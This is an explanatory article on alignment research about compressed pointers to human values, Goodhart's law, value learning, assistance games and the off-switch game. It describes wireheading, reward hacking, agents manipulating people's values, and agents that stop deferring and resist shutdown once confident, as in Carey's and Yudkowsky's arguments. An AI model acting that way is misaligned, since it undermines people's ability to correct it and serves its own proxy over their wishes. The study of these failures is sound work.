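# Compressed pointers: aligned goals without a full description of human values

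## What is a compressed pointer to human values?

A compressed pointer to human values is a short goal that refers to what people want without spelling it out. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue what people intend, but people often have such goals too. For example, a carer on her first morning with a new patient wants him to have a good day. She does not yet know whether he takes sugar, likes the radio on, or would rather spend twenty minutes doing up his own buttons than let her do it. Her goal is "what this patient would want", which includes none of these details but is enough to make her ask and watch. When she finds out that he hates the radio, she switches it off, but her goal has not changed.

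In alignment research, a value function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a carer or a program, and it picks the actions it expects to score well. The patient's value function covers tea, radio, buttons and thousands of other things, but the carer's can be one line long: an outcome is good to the degree that the patient would want it. A world model is an agent's internal representation of how things are and how they change. The carer's includes what the pills do and how far the patient can walk. An ontology is the set of concepts that make up a world model. The carer's includes pain, boredom and dignity, while the software in the bedside monitor has concepts for pulse and blood oxygen but not for boredom. Value learning means building an agent that, like the carer, infers what people want from evidence and acts on what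 it infers. The target of a pointer is whatever it actually picks out, which may differ from what its designers meant. For example, "what he wants" could pick out what the patient asks for, or what he would ask for if he understood his diagnosis.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracks a goal under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises the measure hard. For example, suppose a care home rewards its staff when patients rarely press the call button. At first the staff bring water before patients have to ring for it, but under enough pressure somebody moves the button out of reach.

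### Why not write the values down?

The obvious alternative to a pointer is a full description, which means listing what people value and building the agent to pursue that list. The arguments against this are known as complexity of value and fragility of value. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, states the complexity claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. The claim is that an AI that had to do right without observing humans any further would need a large amount of information in its preferences.

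Part of the evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and its items are hard to reduce to one another. An agent that cares only about happiness and has little power might well give people more freedom, because freedom makes them happier. With a great deal of power, it would produce more happiness by filling the world with brains fixed at maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to give people freedom.

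The entry adds a counting argument. Suppose a full statement of human values takes 1,000 bytes. There are 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as many 1,000-byte strings as 990-byte strings, so only a tiny fraction of the longer strings can have a description even ten bytes shorter. The argument gives only a prior expectation, and it treats human values as if they had been drawn at random, which they were not. The entry concedes that a very short program might pick out human values by rerunning whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. It excludes such a program because of the computing power required and the minds it would create and discard, so its thesis covers only methods that people could acceptably use.

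Fragility is the separate claim that a nearly complete description of human values may secure almost none of the value. A description with 950 of the 1,000 bytes in place might cover everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to live it. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, which does not reach a person 90 percent similar to your friend. The wiki also raises the possibility that only some human values matter morally and that these form a manageable subset, which would make the problem easier.

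The complexity thesis rules out solutions that are both simple and, in Arbital's word, "non-meta". Yudkowsky explained to a reader that a "meta" solution adds a level of indirection, as when an AI models human minds and wants, or detects ambiguities in what people have told it and asks about them. A compressed pointer is a solution of this kind, so the thesis does not rule it out. But according to the Arbital entry, nobody yet knows a simple rule that takes observations of humans and returns their true values. Another reader doubted that complexity was the point. He argued that even if every human were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one written specification of that wish. On this view, indirection would be useful for simple values too.

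### Why a rough copy is risky

Goodhart's law is the standard reason to doubt that an approximate list of human values would be close enough. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The familiar version says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite a small example from machine learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A program trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it collect points by crashing round in circles.

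Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on, take over four mechanisms from earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant:

- In the regressional case the measure is merely imperfect. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone gets a decent team, but a less able one than the heights suggested.
- In the causal case the measure and the goal go together without the measure producing the goal, so that carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine-learning example: if informative answers tend to be long, a system that selects for length gets longer answers and no better ones.
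- In the extremal case hard optimisation leads to unusual situations in which the old correlation no longer holds.
- In the adversarial case another agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

Roughly, regressional problems appear at low levels of optimisation, while adversarial problems appear only at high levels. Demski and Garrabrant therefore warn against assuming that success with some of the mechanisms means success with all of them.

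The amount of damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, an option that scores 10 points above average has an expected true value only 5 points above average, but higher scores still mean better options. If the error instead has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are much more common than huge successes. A higher score is then more likely to be the result of an error, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same distinction between a weak regime, in which further optimisation becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm.

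These results are conditional. Demski's 2021 post *The Pointers Problem* makes a less conditional claim, that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded, noting that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. The mathematics does not determine whether the errors in a written description of human values have thin or thick tails. The worry is better founded for very capable agents than for weak ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the designers have specified that proxy with an astronomical number of bits. In the same model, even a crude proxy can do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

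### Aligned goals without the same goals

If a full description of human values can't be written and a rough one is dangerous, a designer might try to give the agent only a reference to those values and let it learn the rest. Demski named this idea a compressed pointer. In *The Pointers Problem* (Demski, 2021), he explains that an agent can have the abstract goal of cooperating with humans without knowing very much about them, which he describes as "having aligned goals without having the same goals". The agent aims to cooperate with human goals without yet having a full description of them, so its value function might be much simpler than the human one.

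The goal is short, but the agent can eventually know much more than the goal states. After a year the carer may know her patient better than his children do, and all of that knowledge is in her world model. Demski states the compressed pointer problem as how to give a system a small amount of information that refers to human values, so that the system then does its best to learn them properly. The system still needs the information that a complete specification would contain, and the hope is that most of it can come from people after the system has started work.

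Demski also gives a machine learning version of the question, which is how to specify a loss function for learning human values. A loss function is a formula that turns a system's errors into a number, and training adjusts the system to reduce that number. The formula may take a few lines of code while the trained system contains billions of learned numbers, so a short loss function that reliably led to a good model of human values would literally be a compressed pointer. Demski observes that much research on value learning assumes the loss function should produce a model of a human in three parts: what the person wants, what the person believes, and how the person falls short of acting rationally on both. An AI could then keep the wants, replace the beliefs with better ones and leave out the lapses. Demski doubts that values and beliefs separate so cleanly. Alex Turner, another alignment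 researcher, objects to framing the question in terms of loss functions, because he thinks what matters is what a trained system comes to care about.

### Using a measure and mentioning it

A goal that refers to something, unlike a goal that contains it, can end up being about the reference instead of the thing itself. Philosophers of language draw a similar distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the name and is about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name and is about a word.

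A cleaning robot might contain a box that inspects the room and outputs a cleanliness score. If the robot's goal is a high score from the box, it predicts what the box will output after each plan and picks the plan with the highest number. It could mop the floor, or it could open the box and fix the output at the maximum. Tampering has the higher predicted score, so the robot tampers, a failure called wireheading. In a different design, the robot uses the box as it is today to score each predicted future. The floor is still dirty in the future where the robot has tampered, so today's box gives that future a low score and the robot mops instead.

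The tampering robot maximises the box's reading, even if it has altered that reading itself, while the mopping robot maximises the quantity the box measures. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described agents like the mopping robot as observation-utility maximisers. Demski and Garrabrant remark that an advanced reward-seeking agent will work against any measure meant to keep it from seizing control of its reward, but that switching to this design removes the problem.

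Nobody has a copy of the rule that people use to score outcomes. It is in their heads, and a designer can only refer to it. An agent whose goal is "whatever these people want" might satisfy that goal by changing the people, because it has no copy of their current values that would give such a plan a low score. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that this problem also involves some confusion of use and mention, though they admit that the diagnosis does not suggest a remedy.

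In programming, a pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of some data instead of the data itself. On a 64-bit machine it takes up eight bytes, whether the data is a single number or a whole film. When the program follows the pointer, or "dereferences" it, it gets whatever is at that address at that moment. The carer's goal is also short and stays up to date when her patient's wishes change. Demski's pointer is "compressed" in the sense that it is shorter than a full description of the values it refers to. Pointer compression has a different meaning in programming. *Transparent Pointer Compression for Linked Data Structures* (Lattner and Adve, 2005) describes shortening the addresses themselves from 64 bits to 32 to save memory.

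A more serious difference is that hardware determines what is at a memory address, but nothing comparable determines what "what these people want" refers to. A short LessWrong note, *the pointers problem*, describes the general difficulty as finding a function from the things in an agent's model to the things in the world, so that the chair in the model leads to the chair in the room. That function is harder to find for a want than for a chair.

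### From stable pointers to five problems

Demski first wrote about this in a 2017 forum post, *Stable Pointers to Value*, which grew out of a conversation with Garrabrant. He distinguished the easy problem of an agent tampering with its own reward from the hard problem of making an agent want to satisfy a human without giving it a reason to make the human easier to satisfy. Dewey's design addresses only the easy problem.

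In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant state the hard problem as a requirement for stable pointers to what we value, meaning "an indirect reference to values not directly available to be optimized", which does not encourage an agent to hack the place where the values are stored. They find the same difficulty inside a single agent. A system that builds houses might create a part of itself to design the stairs. That part should care about stairs only as parts of a house, but it cannot carry the whole goal of house-building, since the work was divided to give it a smaller problem. It also cannot set out to learn the whole system's values. Its pointer has to be short because the part itself is small, whereas the carer's is short because she does not know her patient yet.

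Demski wrote the 2021 post to clarify what John Wentworth had called the pointers problem, after finding in conversation that people disagreed about which difficulty was the main one. Demski judged that his own earlier treatment had been vague and had essentially been about the danger of an agent manipulating people. The new post gives that danger its own heading and uses "compressed pointer" more narrowly, to mean a small amount of information that gets value learning started. It lists Goodhart's law as number zero, the background assumption that makes a pointer's accuracy matter, followed by five problems.

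1. Amplified values: people cannot evaluate options well enough for their actual judgments to be the right thing to optimise, so somebody has to say what judging better would mean.
2. The compressed pointer problem: designers cannot realistically hand over human values in full, and need a small amount of information that refers to them and leads a system to learn them appropriately.
3. Identifiability: many different sets of values fit the same human behaviour, and a "no free lunch" result of Stuart Armstrong's shows that preferring simple explanations does not single out the right one.
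4. Ontology mismatch: an AI that knew human values exactly might still be unable to act on them, because people's values use concepts that its world model lacks.
5. Wireheading and human manipulation: an agent that maximises human values while still uncertain about them may have an incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy.

Demski considers the five so closely related that they can look like one big problem. For example, a theory of amplified values needs both an abstract statement of what better judgment is and a concrete method of reaching it, and he presents compressed pointers as the way to get from the statement to the method. The list is based on the assumption that some form of value learning is worth attempting. Demski does not claim that anyone should rely on value learning, and he thinks approaches that don't model humans have had too little attention.

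## Can an agent help people before it knows what they want?

A designer may want a machine to start work as the carer does, knowing almost nothing about the person it serves. The designer then needs a rule for choosing actions when the right value function is unknown, and there is one that can be written in a single line.

### Dewey's rule

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the agent's single value function with a set of candidates and gave each of them a probability. He called the result a value learner. It scores an action a as follows:

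score(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Here h is a possible history, meaning everything the agent will have seen and done by the end of its work, and U is a candidate value function. P(h | a) is the probability that h comes about if the agent does a now. U(h) is the score U gives h, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right candidate, given h. For each history that might follow from an action, the agent averages the candidates' scores, weighting each candidate by P(U | h). It then averages those results across histories, weighting each history by P(h | a), and takes the action with the highest average.

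The agent has a reason to learn because it weighs the candidates by the evidence it would have at the end of each history, which may be much better than the evidence it has today.

### Tidying a desk

Suppose a household robot finds a desk covered in paper. Based on what it knows about people and desks, it estimates a 0.6 probability that the owner wants the desk tidy. If she does, tidying gains 10 points. If she doesn't, because she has arranged the piles in her own order, tidying loses 20 points. Asking her loses 1 point for the interruption, and she answers truthfully.

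| Choice | She wants it tidy | She doesn't | Expected score at 0.6 | Expected score at probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy now | +10 | −20 | −2 | 30p − 20 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | +9 | −1 | 5 | 10p − 1 |

Tidying at once scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing. If the robot asks, it tidies only after a yes, so it scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5. The robot therefore asks, although nobody gave it a rule about asking.

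Without the term P(U | h), the robot would judge every history by today's probabilities. It would still count tidying as a loss of 2 even after the owner said yes, so its best plan after any answer would be to leave the desk alone. Asking would therefore lower its score by one point without changing what it does next.

The score for asking, 10p − 1, equals the score for tidying without asking, 30p − 20, at p = 0.95. Above that, the robot tidies without asking. Below p = 0.1, it doesn't ask, because a yes is too unlikely to justify the interruption. In between, it asks, because asking loses only one point, less than the expected loss from tidying without asking. That expected loss is the probability of being wrong times the damage, so at p = 0.95 it is 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as the loss from asking. If the papers were the only copy of a manuscript and the damage were 10,000 points, the robot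 would have to be 99.99 percent sure before it tidied without asking.

The answer doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If the owner is half listening and gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking still scores 3.6.

### Assistance games

The owner in this example only answers questions, but real people also point, demonstrate and correct, and they adapt their behavior to whoever is watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this mathematically by making the human a second player. Later papers call this setup an assistance game.

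The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and probabilities for how the world changes after both act. Its reward function R has a parameter θ, which represents everything that distinguishes one person's wishes from another's. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution both players know, but only the human sees its value. On every turn, both players see the state of the world, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions. Each tries to maximize the total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

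The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of θ changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. A robot that watched her and adopted her reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would try to get coffee for her.

The paper proves that this two-player problem can be reduced to a problem for one agent who cannot see part of the world, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Cooperative games in which both sides have private information are exponentially harder. The reduction means the robot can play optimally using only the state of the world and its current belief about θ, without remembering how it came to that belief.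 But POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the optimal solution assumes that both players follow a strategy fixed in advance, which the paper describes as clearly infeasible in reality.

They also prove that doing a task well is not always the best way to teach it. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to work this way then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to choose actions that teach the robot, and a robot that assumes they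 are only trying to do the task well will misread them.

### How much does a vague understanding rule out?

A value learner has to start with some probabilities, and they may be poor. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *Act based agents* that rough ones are enough to avoid the worst outcomes if the agent serves its user's short-term preferences. Such an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. An agent that starts with a slightly wrong interpretation of human preferences will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will lead it to a better interpretation. Christiano compares the right behaviour to a point inside a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours, so designers only have to get the agent somewhere inside the crater.

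The desk arithmetic supports him when the damage would be large. A robot that puts the loss at 10,000 points will ask before acting if it thinks the chance of being wrong is 40 percent, and it will still ask if it thinks the chance is 1 percent, so errors in that estimate hardly matter. It only needs to know that the loss would be enormous, and nearly any description of people includes that they don't want to die.

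The argument is weaker where the harm is small or hard to recognise. Almost any model of people would predict that a slow, elderly man would like help with his buttons. A robot that is 97 percent sure of this will dress him every morning without asking, and he will gradually lose something he cared about. Manipulation is a harder case, because Christiano relies on the agent to avoid it. A carer might tell her patient that a walk will do him good, or that his daughter will be upset if he stays in. A vague understanding of people doesn't determine where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Asking doesn't always help either. A patient with dementia may beg to go home to a house that he sold ten years ago, and asking him "Do you want to go home?" won't settle what the carer should do.

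Christiano also acknowledges that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. If a plan has bad effects thirty years later that the user can't foresee, her approval won't prevent them. He therefore thinks users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He considers this less demanding than it sounds, because users could get help from other agents of the same kind, delegate to people they trust, and take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

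### The off-switch game

A robot that asks about a desk might also let people switch it off, for the same reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces the question to one decision by a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's ignorance by drawing the action's value to the human at random. The human sees this value, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

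Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, gives the example of a robot that could book its owner an expensive hotel. As far as the robot knows, the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she allows the booking in the 60 percent of cases where it is good for her, and the average value in those cases is 30. In the other 40 percent, she switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative, so the robot does not disable its off switch.

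In general, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), where U is the unknown value of the action, because the human stops the action whenever U is negative. This is never less than the robot could get by acting at once or switching itself off. But the result depends on two assumptions stated in *The Off-Switch Game*, that the human is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain about what she wants. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26e, so the robot does better to book without her once she is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time. Or suppose the robot is sure that the booking is worth between 0 and 20. The average is still 10, but she has no bad bookings to prevent, so waiting gains nothing, and it loses value if she switches the robot off by mistake.

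### When deference runs out

A robot of this kind defers because it expects to learn something, so a confident robot has no reason to defer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Smitha Milli and colleagues treated this as desirable in 2017, while Ryan Carey treated it as a flaw. In favour of Milli's view, people sometimes give orders that go against their own wishes, and a robot that correctly recognises such an order serves them better by ignoring it. For example, a car should not stop on the motorway because a toddler has pressed the off switch.

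This defence assumes that the robot's confidence is justified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the desk example, suppose a programmer mistakenly sets the robot's starting probability that the owner wants a tidy desk at 0.97, when only 60 percent of owners do. The robot never asks, and it loses 2 points per desk on average where it could have gained 5. The problem is worse if the programmer leaves the right value function out of the candidates. A candidate with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so an owner who keeps her piles in a special order cannot correct the robot by complaining.

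Carey concludes that researchers should look for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, such a system might need only one small, verified module to be correct, instead of the whole prior (the robot's starting probabilities) and the whole reward function. That amounts to designing the robot to accept correction, instead of hoping that it will do so because it is uncertain about what people want.

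The existing formal guarantees for assistance games depend on demanding assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot in such a game never keeps running when a vigilant human would have asked it to stop. The robot must have control over its own shutdown, know what the human has observed and be able to work out the model's hidden variable from its own observations. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the proof no longer applies if she does so even once.

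A person can be unable to correct a robot even if the robot has made no error and isn't especially sure of itself. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. She places one of the remaining blocks, then the robot places the other. She wants both at the side. The only other shape the robot considers possible has one at the side and one on top, and the robot starts out 70 percent sure of that shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot adds one at the side and completes the wrong shape. If she puts it at the side, her move fits both shapes. The robot's belief in the right one rises from 30 percent to only 46 percent, so it puts its own block on top. Neither move gets her the shape she wants, and the same is true whenever the robot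 starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong one.

The problem is that the robot interprets her move as if she were building alone, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have it treat the move as a signal. Someone who wanted the other shape would do slightly better by putting her block on top, because that leaves the robot in less doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean that she wants both at the side, and after that move the robot is certain of it, whatever it believed before. Their proof assumes a perfectly rational human, and they tested the method only on this block problem. Earlier researchers had warned that a robot that reads actions as signals relies more on judging correctly whether the person is trying to teach it.

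Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Russell's, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The post's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has good reason to ask people about colours, but it will make the paperclips whatever they answer.

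Even if people know something about an AI's true goal that it doesn't, Yudkowsky argues, the AI will see a better option than letting them switch it off. It can stay on, study people until it has learned everything their behaviour can reveal, and then act without them. In the desk example, suppose the robot could learn the owner's wishes by reading her diary, which would lower its score by 0.1, instead of by asking her, which lowers it by 1. It would then score 5.9 instead of 5 and would not need her answer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being shut down today, because a shutdown would stop it from acting on what it will learn. If its prior eventually leads it to the wrong values, it will resist correction just as if someone had given it those values at the start.

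If designers tried to prevent this by making the AI believe that observation can never settle what people want, the AI would lose its reason to defer, because it would also believe that it could learn nothing from people reaching for the switch. An AI whose uncertainty no evidence could resolve would average over the possible value functions and act as if it had a single fixed one.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an agent with a good prior would end up knowing what people want, so switching it off would not help them. Yudkowsky agrees, and writes that designers with a prior that reliably led from evidence to people's true values could tell the AI to improve itself at any speed. He thinks such a prior might be short enough to serve as a compressed pointer. The disagreement is about whether anyone can write one, and in 2017 he knew of no formal proposal that had survived criticism.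 People want an off switch mainly in case they have got the prior wrong, and then the agent's uncertainty about values does not guarantee that the switch will work.

### Experiments

In the first experiments, which were small simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated person steer a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then had to collect rewards on its own from a random starting point. The person gave either an expert demonstration, going straight to the square with the highest reward and staying there, or an instructive one, visiting all the areas with high rewards. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations. It also learned best when it expected the person to be somewhat imperfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions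 predicted the same path for it to tell them apart. Since the person was an algorithm, the experiment is weak evidence about how people actually teach.

In 2018 Dhruv Malik and colleagues found an exact method that reduced computation by an exponential factor, but researchers could still solve only tiny games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies allowed around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

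*AssistanceZero* moved to the building game Minecraft, where the assistant had to help someone build a house without seeing the plan. The world was a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, which allowed about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gained a point for each correct block and lost a point for each wrong one. A standard learning algorithm called PPO failed completely. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, much as the desk robot would leave the papers alone if it had no way of asking.

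Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded by separating prediction from action. Their neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to plan ahead. They trained the assistant with a simulated human based on recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. On new houses, a simulated human took 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with the trained assistant. The assistant built 26 percent of the house, compared with 3 percent for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert.

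Real people then tried the assistant. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the new one 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were especially impressed that it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

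This is good evidence that an agent can be useful before it knows the goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence about deference, because the prior was good. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the researchers had no comparable set of human lives to train on. They also did not compare their assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for chatbots, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

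*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, makes the desk calculation in words. A language model proposes several interpretations of a request and weighs them against the conversation so far. REVOIR then simulates how the user might answer various questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

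The assistant also asked less when users could correct it afterwards, as it should according to the arithmetic. If the owner of the desk could put her papers back for a penalty of 2 points instead of 20, tidying at once would score 5.2 and asking would score 5. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning. The users in all these tests were language models, so nobody yet knows how well the method works with people.

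A model also has to estimate its own uncertainty accurately, because a confidence threshold of 0.95 is of little use if the model is about as likely to be right at 0.7. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) examined models that had to either place pieces or ask a question first. The models asked more often when they were less certain, but when they went ahead, their uncertainty hardly distinguished wrong placements from correct ones. It scored between 0.55 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule that hedged whenever uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57 to 68 percent of the wrong placements, but it would also have flagged 41 to 48 percent of the correct ones.

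### What the agent must know from the start

Dewey claimed that a value learner could learn and maximise any unknown value function, provided that its designers gave it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. His formula represents this idea as the term P(U | h) but doesn't specify where it comes from. The desk robot treats "yes" from the owner as proof that she wants a tidy desk. Its designers must also decide what a shrug means, or a sigh, or a "yes" from someone who is too polite to say no. All such evidence is hard to interpret because people often act against their own wishes. A careless rule can be worse than an incomplete one. If silence counts as consent, the robot can get consent by asking when nobody is at home.

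The agent also needs to know whose wishes matter. An assistance game specifies which player is the human, so the robot never has to identify her. In the Minecraft study the software established which player was the human, and REVOIR assumes that the user opens the conversation and answers when the assistant asks. In a real household, the reply might come from the cleaner, a four-year-old, the television or another AI writing from the owner's account. If the owner and her husband disagree about the desk, the robot also needs a way to weigh their wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of groups of people with competing objectives to future work.

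An agent can improve its ideas about both matters by listening to people, but it can't get its first ideas that way. Before it can ask people who counts as a person, it must already have some idea of whom to ask and what their answers mean. Even a short pointer to human values must therefore include these first ideas.

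## Which short goals could stand in for human values?

"What this patient would want" leaves open what counts as wanting. Suppose the patient has a weak heart and asks for more salt on his eggs. One carer refuses, because she thinks he wouldn't want salt if he understood his diagnosis. Another explains the risk and passes the salt if he still asks for it. A third puts salt, pepper and lemon juice within his reach and lets him choose. Researchers have proposed similar goals for machines. A machine could aim at what people would want if they judged better, follow their instructions and accept their corrections, or give them more options and leave the choice to them.

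### What people would want if they judged better

Demski calls the first target amplified values. He explains in *The Pointers Problem* that even a perfect model of people's present judgment would not be enough, because people can examine only a small part of what a plan would do to the world. An agent that searched millions of plans for the one they rated highest would therefore find a plan that looks good in the part they examine, but its other effects could be bad.

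One reader of the post replied that people usually compare two actions that differ in a few respects, ignoring everything the choice doesn't affect, and hardly ever rate a whole outcome. On this view, amplification has to help people compare actions that differ in much more complicated ways, such as two plans for a country's health service.

The best-known definition of better judgment is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A and asks for A. A helper who gives him box A respects his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would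 have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

A person's decision can also conflict with his own moral beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

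He offers three rough measures of how far to trust a conclusion like this. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once but might take years to accept the point about Steve. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as with someone who wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. Where spread and muddle are large, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

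Yudkowsky also wanted warnings to count for more than requests. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

The goal fits into one sentence and contains no moral principles, but an agent that pursued it would need to model individual minds in detail, including how they would change by learning and by arguing with one another. Animals and future generations count only as far as the extrapolated people would care about them. The goal may also override what people decide today. Yudkowsky thinks that human helpers should go no further than what a friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives.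 If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. The carer who refused the salt should therefore explain the risk and then pass the salt. Yudkowsky holds that a superhuman AI needs different precautions, since it could kill everyone by granting a foolish wish.

A critic can object that "if people knew more" does not yet describe a procedure, because the answer may depend on the order in which people learn things and on who teaches them. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers have to write a first version of the procedure, which he calls the initial dynamic, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He replies that they need not get it exactly right. The first version has to be good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer, and it can then replace itself with that one. If people would rather not have their volition extrapolated at all,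 it should shut down.

This reply deals with mistakes that the first version can notice. Yudkowsky conceded that several satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures, each approving of itself. The programmers would then have made a choice for humanity without knowing it. He also acknowledged that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. He revised the theory before finishing the essay. He had written rules for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, but within two days he decided that such rules could make the first version too hard to replace.

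### One person and many copies

CEV has the abstract statement that Demski asks for, in words that Yudkowsky calls poetic, but it lacks a concrete method that anyone could use today. Christiano proposed a definition in 2016 that comes closer to having both. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The corresponding goal is to do what Hugh would advise after consulting the machine.

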